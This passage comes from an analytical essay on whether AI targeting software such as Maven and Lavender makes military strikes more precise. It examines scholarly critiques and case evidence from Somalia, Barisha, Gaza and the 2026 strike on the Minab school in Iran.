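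The objection is also weaker for tanks and missile launchers, whose military purpose is usually visible. Suchman's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses Ukrainian drones that, according to their developers, identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. She observes that armed forces do not publish enough for outsiders to check such systems. Her complaint is fair, and an apparent tank may be a decoy or have a crew trying to surrender, but investigators can at least establish afterwards whether the object was a tank.

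Her comparison with predictive policing is less helpful here. She cites an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that fewer than 1% of the predictions it examined matched reported crimes. Forecasting a crime is much more like guessing who will become a threat than like recognising a vehicle. Suchman herself says in AI Now Institute's *What is AI Part 2* that robots have succeeded where people have effectively closed off the robots' surroundings, as on an assembly line. No battlefield is that orderly, but an open front between two regular armies comes closer than a town where fighters live among civilians.

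Lewis and Ilachinski proposed software that looks for civilians, which changes the consequences of a mistake. If the software reports a bystander who is not there, the crew delays or loses a strike. If it misses one, the crew may be no worse off than before, unless they have come to rely on it and stopped looking for themselves. The phrase "can only" does not allow for tools of this kind.

### The argument since 2023

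*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) uses Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023 to examine how military funding draws academic AI researchers into military work. In an essay for the AI Now Institute in early 2024, Suchman argued that Israel's bombing of Gaza had shifted the case for AI targeting from precision to the speed of destruction.

In 2025 Suchman drew on reporting by the journalist Azmat Khan, whose team examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes between 2014 and 2018. Khan also spent years visiting the places that had been bombed. She found that the military had failed to detect civilians, investigate on the ground or learn from its mistakes, and that death rates were far higher than the official numbers. Suchman takes this as evidence that more sensors would not have solved the problem. A fair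 test of AI targeting would require establishing who died, and Khan's work shows that outsiders can sometimes do this.

Other scholars have taken up her argument. Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) applies the phrase "reinvention of accuracy" to the use of phone metadata and location algorithms in targeted killing. Two lawyers, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, make a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They note that a strike can count as technically precise if it hits its intended target, and that better technology has not resolved misidentification.

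Their main addition is that using software to search for suspicious associations and unusual movements gives commanders more people and buildings to consider attacking. This contributes to what they call "warification," in which people stretch war, and the law that governs it, to cover places and activities that used to lie outside it. They write, "The result is not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets."

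Dorsey and Moffett would accept some military AI, but they want armed forces to take seriously the duty to verify a target and the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. They say that states instead move too quickly to the proportionality assessment. In the invented town, if the classifier's flag is the only evidence, each of the 585 people is much more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so the rule on doubt would protect them all until somebody found better evidence.

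In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey ask how anyone could know whether AI improves these decisions. They argue that companies mostly test their models in fixed, controlled settings, which reveals little about how officers use them under pressure. They want states to test the model before deployment, together with its data, screens and operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. Smith made much the same point in 1985, when he wrote that systems of computers and people must work as a whole.

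Shoker and Dorsey apply this standard to protective software too. The Pentagon says that its centre for civilian protection developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, and reports a 97% cut in the time needed to validate information about civilians during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster validation does not mean the information is accurate, and that nobody has independently verified the claim. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. They also argue that if technology makes further precautions feasible, the law may expect armed forces with that technology to take those precautions.

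They conclude that without independent tests, claims of AI precision are "impossible to verify". The same lack of evidence counts against Suchman's "can only". A fair test could have analysts judge past cases, some with the software and some without, and compare their decisions with what investigators later established on the ground.

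## What strikes in Somalia, Gaza and Iran show

Defenders and critics of AI targeting disagree about whether AI lowers the share of strikes that hit the wrong people, and whether it raises the number of strikes enough to outweigh any such reduction. Evidence could in principle answer both questions. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes and 10 of them hit the wrong people. If AI halves the error rate to 5% but lets the air force make 1,000 strikes, 50 will hit the wrong people.

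A defender could answer that the other 950 strikes hit real military targets and may have ended the war sooner. So a fair test would compare the whole war with the same war fought without AI, under the same rules. Nobody can observe that second war, so researchers have to compare the periods before and after the software arrived, or investigate individual strikes.

### Somalia and Barisha

The United States has attacked al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, in Somalia for many years. In December 2017, Maven's image-recognition software arrived at an airbase that US special forces used. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. The first three rows below give figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths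 Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from an increase in deaths per strike.

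Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reading of these numbers. But the numbers are too small to show that each strike became more dangerous. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap this wide between the two shares about one time in five.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than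 triple the previous year's number. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Somalia, so the software cannot have caused most of the increase.

Comparing the nine months of looser rules without Maven with the months that followed would be cleaner. It would still mix strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article, that the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is also secret.

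Even the number of civilians killed is disputed. US Africa Command once claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. If that was true, there were no civilian deaths for Maven to prevent in those strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported that Amnesty International alleged the same day that five of the strikes had killed 14 civilians.

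The early software also may not have been good enough to help. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven is a main source for Shabibi's article, wrote that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. These scores measure only object recognition, and the software may have improved since. But software with those scores would have made more mistakes than the analysts if it had replaced them, so it could have reduced errors only by showing them things they had missed.

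Somalia is therefore modest evidence against the claim that AI makes strikes safer, because a dramatic improvement might have shown up even under looser rules, and none did. The case provides very little evidence about whether Maven itself did harm.

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. They kept most of their surveillance on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for Maven's part in the raid, the software detected a vehicle that the military's observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

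Maven correctly detected the car but, as with Suchman's pickup trucks, the detection did not show who was inside, and a person decided to attack. Without Maven, though, the commander might never have known about the car. The Barisha strike is good evidence that AI can lead to an attack on a target that people would otherwise have left alone. But one strike doesn't show how often this happens, or how often the same software warns soldiers of a real threat.

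More disclosure would make such cases easier to judge. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said publicly that Maven had helped find the targets of particular strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Outsiders could connect his case with AI only because Moore had said which strikes used it.

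### Gaza

Israel has described its use of AI mainly as a way to find more targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that its officers had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new targeting division that used AI produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people, are the two systems that have attracted the most attention since the war that began in October 2023.

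Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. The officers, whom he did not name, made these allegations:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.
- The army checked several hundred of its choices by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and approved the system for wide use.
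- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.
- In those weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions of more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that it did not strike when it expected excessive harm to civilians. It has not let outsiders examine the system, so these figures rely on the testimony of six anonymous officers.

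If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the list in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target was male would have caught very few of the mistakes, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass that check.

But an error rate of 10% does not by itself show that AI made identification worse, because nobody has published the error rate of Israeli analysts who did the same work by hand. Their rate may have been higher or lower. The Gaza allegations therefore do not settle whether AI lowers the share of wrongful strikes.

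The rules for strikes in Gaza allowed far more harm than Lavender's errors. In 100 strikes on men whom Lavender had marked as junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean that ten of the men were not militants. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would have permitted up to 1,500 other deaths, though many strikes will have killed far fewer than 15 civilians. Perfect software would have spared the ten men but left the limit unchanged. The officers said that the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. Returning to that rule would have protected far more people than any improvement in Lavender.

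The officers also said that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones, and that it often struck these men at home, after another system signalled that they had arrived. So the army used software to choose these men but tended to attack them with its less accurate bombs, and the arrival alerts helped it strike when their families were likely to be with them.

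The permissive rule and the software still depended on each other. An army that could name only a few hundred junior militants could not have applied the rule to tens of thousands. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, explains the connection without assuming that anyone broke the law. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them. Armies leave many lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike them all. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, imagines a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year. With the AI system, an army that wants to strike as much as it can would come much closer to the legal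 limit, even if every target was genuine.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered stricter rules for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike unlawful if the civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allowing these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that such limits might encourage the other side to place more of its fighters among civilians. He also says his argument about restraint is theoretical. He leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without these systems or would strike as much as its human analysts could manage.

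On the 20-second reviews, Shereshevsky's evidence partly favours the defenders of AI. Critics often warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough thought. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested for it in an experiment that asked people whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Giving them more detail removed the difference. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. People may also be less sceptical of a machine when they have thousands of targets to review and orders to work quickly.

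If the allegations are accurate, Gaza is strong evidence that AI can expand bombing without making it more careful, but only weak evidence that AI caused the destruction, because commanders chose how many civilian deaths to accept.

### Iran

The 2026 air campaign against Iran came closest to the speed that advocates of AI targeting had promised. The United States and Israel began it on February 28, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at the same time. By March 11 the United States had hit 5,500 targets, and Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said both militaries were using Maven.

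Accounts differ on how much of the target list AI produced. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials had been preparing possible targets for several years. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, they reportedly added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack, which left analysts with a much larger database to check.

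On the first morning, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Trump at first blamed Iran, saying its munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". But an American investigation reached the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and that officers had mistakenly targeted the building, which the missiles hit accurately.

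Investigators traced the mistake to old data. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images that the Times examined show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. They also show three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still listed the building as military, and officers at Central Command used its data to set the coordinates. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

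In March, officials told the Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed the people who built the target lists for overlooking subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school, an error the article said AI would be unlikely to make. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argued that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and that choices people had made over many years led to the strike. Outdated maps and poor intelligence work led to a similar mistake before Maven existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the American airstrike killed three people.

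A Bloomberg investigation in September complicated this account. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review, cited by Bloomberg, said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

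*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, adds from the same investigation that some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the site, but it did not. The headline overstates the finding, because Bloomberg's sources also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg had not reported otherwise.

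The two accounts are compatible. People let a database go out of date, Maven used it to recommend a target, and people with very little time accepted the recommendation. If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI proposed the target but did not create the error. The sources' account of misplaced trust is also evidence against the findings of the experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues, at least for officers working at this speed.

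It is harder to say whether the school would have survived in a war without Maven. The false label would still have been there, and the embassy bombing shows that analysts can miss such an error without AI. But a slower campaign might have given somebody time to look at a recent image.

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also reportedly cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm at the military's regional and special commands by more than 90%. According to a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and civilian-harm specialists left the teams that develop targets. Bloomberg reported that no such specialist assessed the Minab site. Central Command's leaders had told Hegseth's staff that the civilian-harm programme "enhanced our precision and accuracy", according to Defense One (2026), although the Army's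 civilian leadership considered it redundant. If the commanders were right, the Pentagon cut one source of precision while relying more heavily on another.

Defenders of AI can also find some support in the Minab strike. Lewis and Ilachinski's proposed image-comparison software might catch a change such as a painted playground. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions suggest that using AI to protect civilians is practical, but US forces had already struck more than 1,000 targets in a day without them.

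Minab is therefore strong evidence that Maven, as US forces used it on the first day, did not prevent an error that had been visible in satellite images for years. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would have produced 13 mistaken strikes across the 13,000 targets that Stanley cited, and nobody has published the count needed to calculate the actual rate.

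A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack on the school was a war crime. The Pentagon has been slower to publish its findings, although an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a Pentagon plan to withhold the results until after the midterm elections, and by October 23 the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The full review could show how long officers spent on the school, what Maven displayed to them, and whether anyone opened a recent image.
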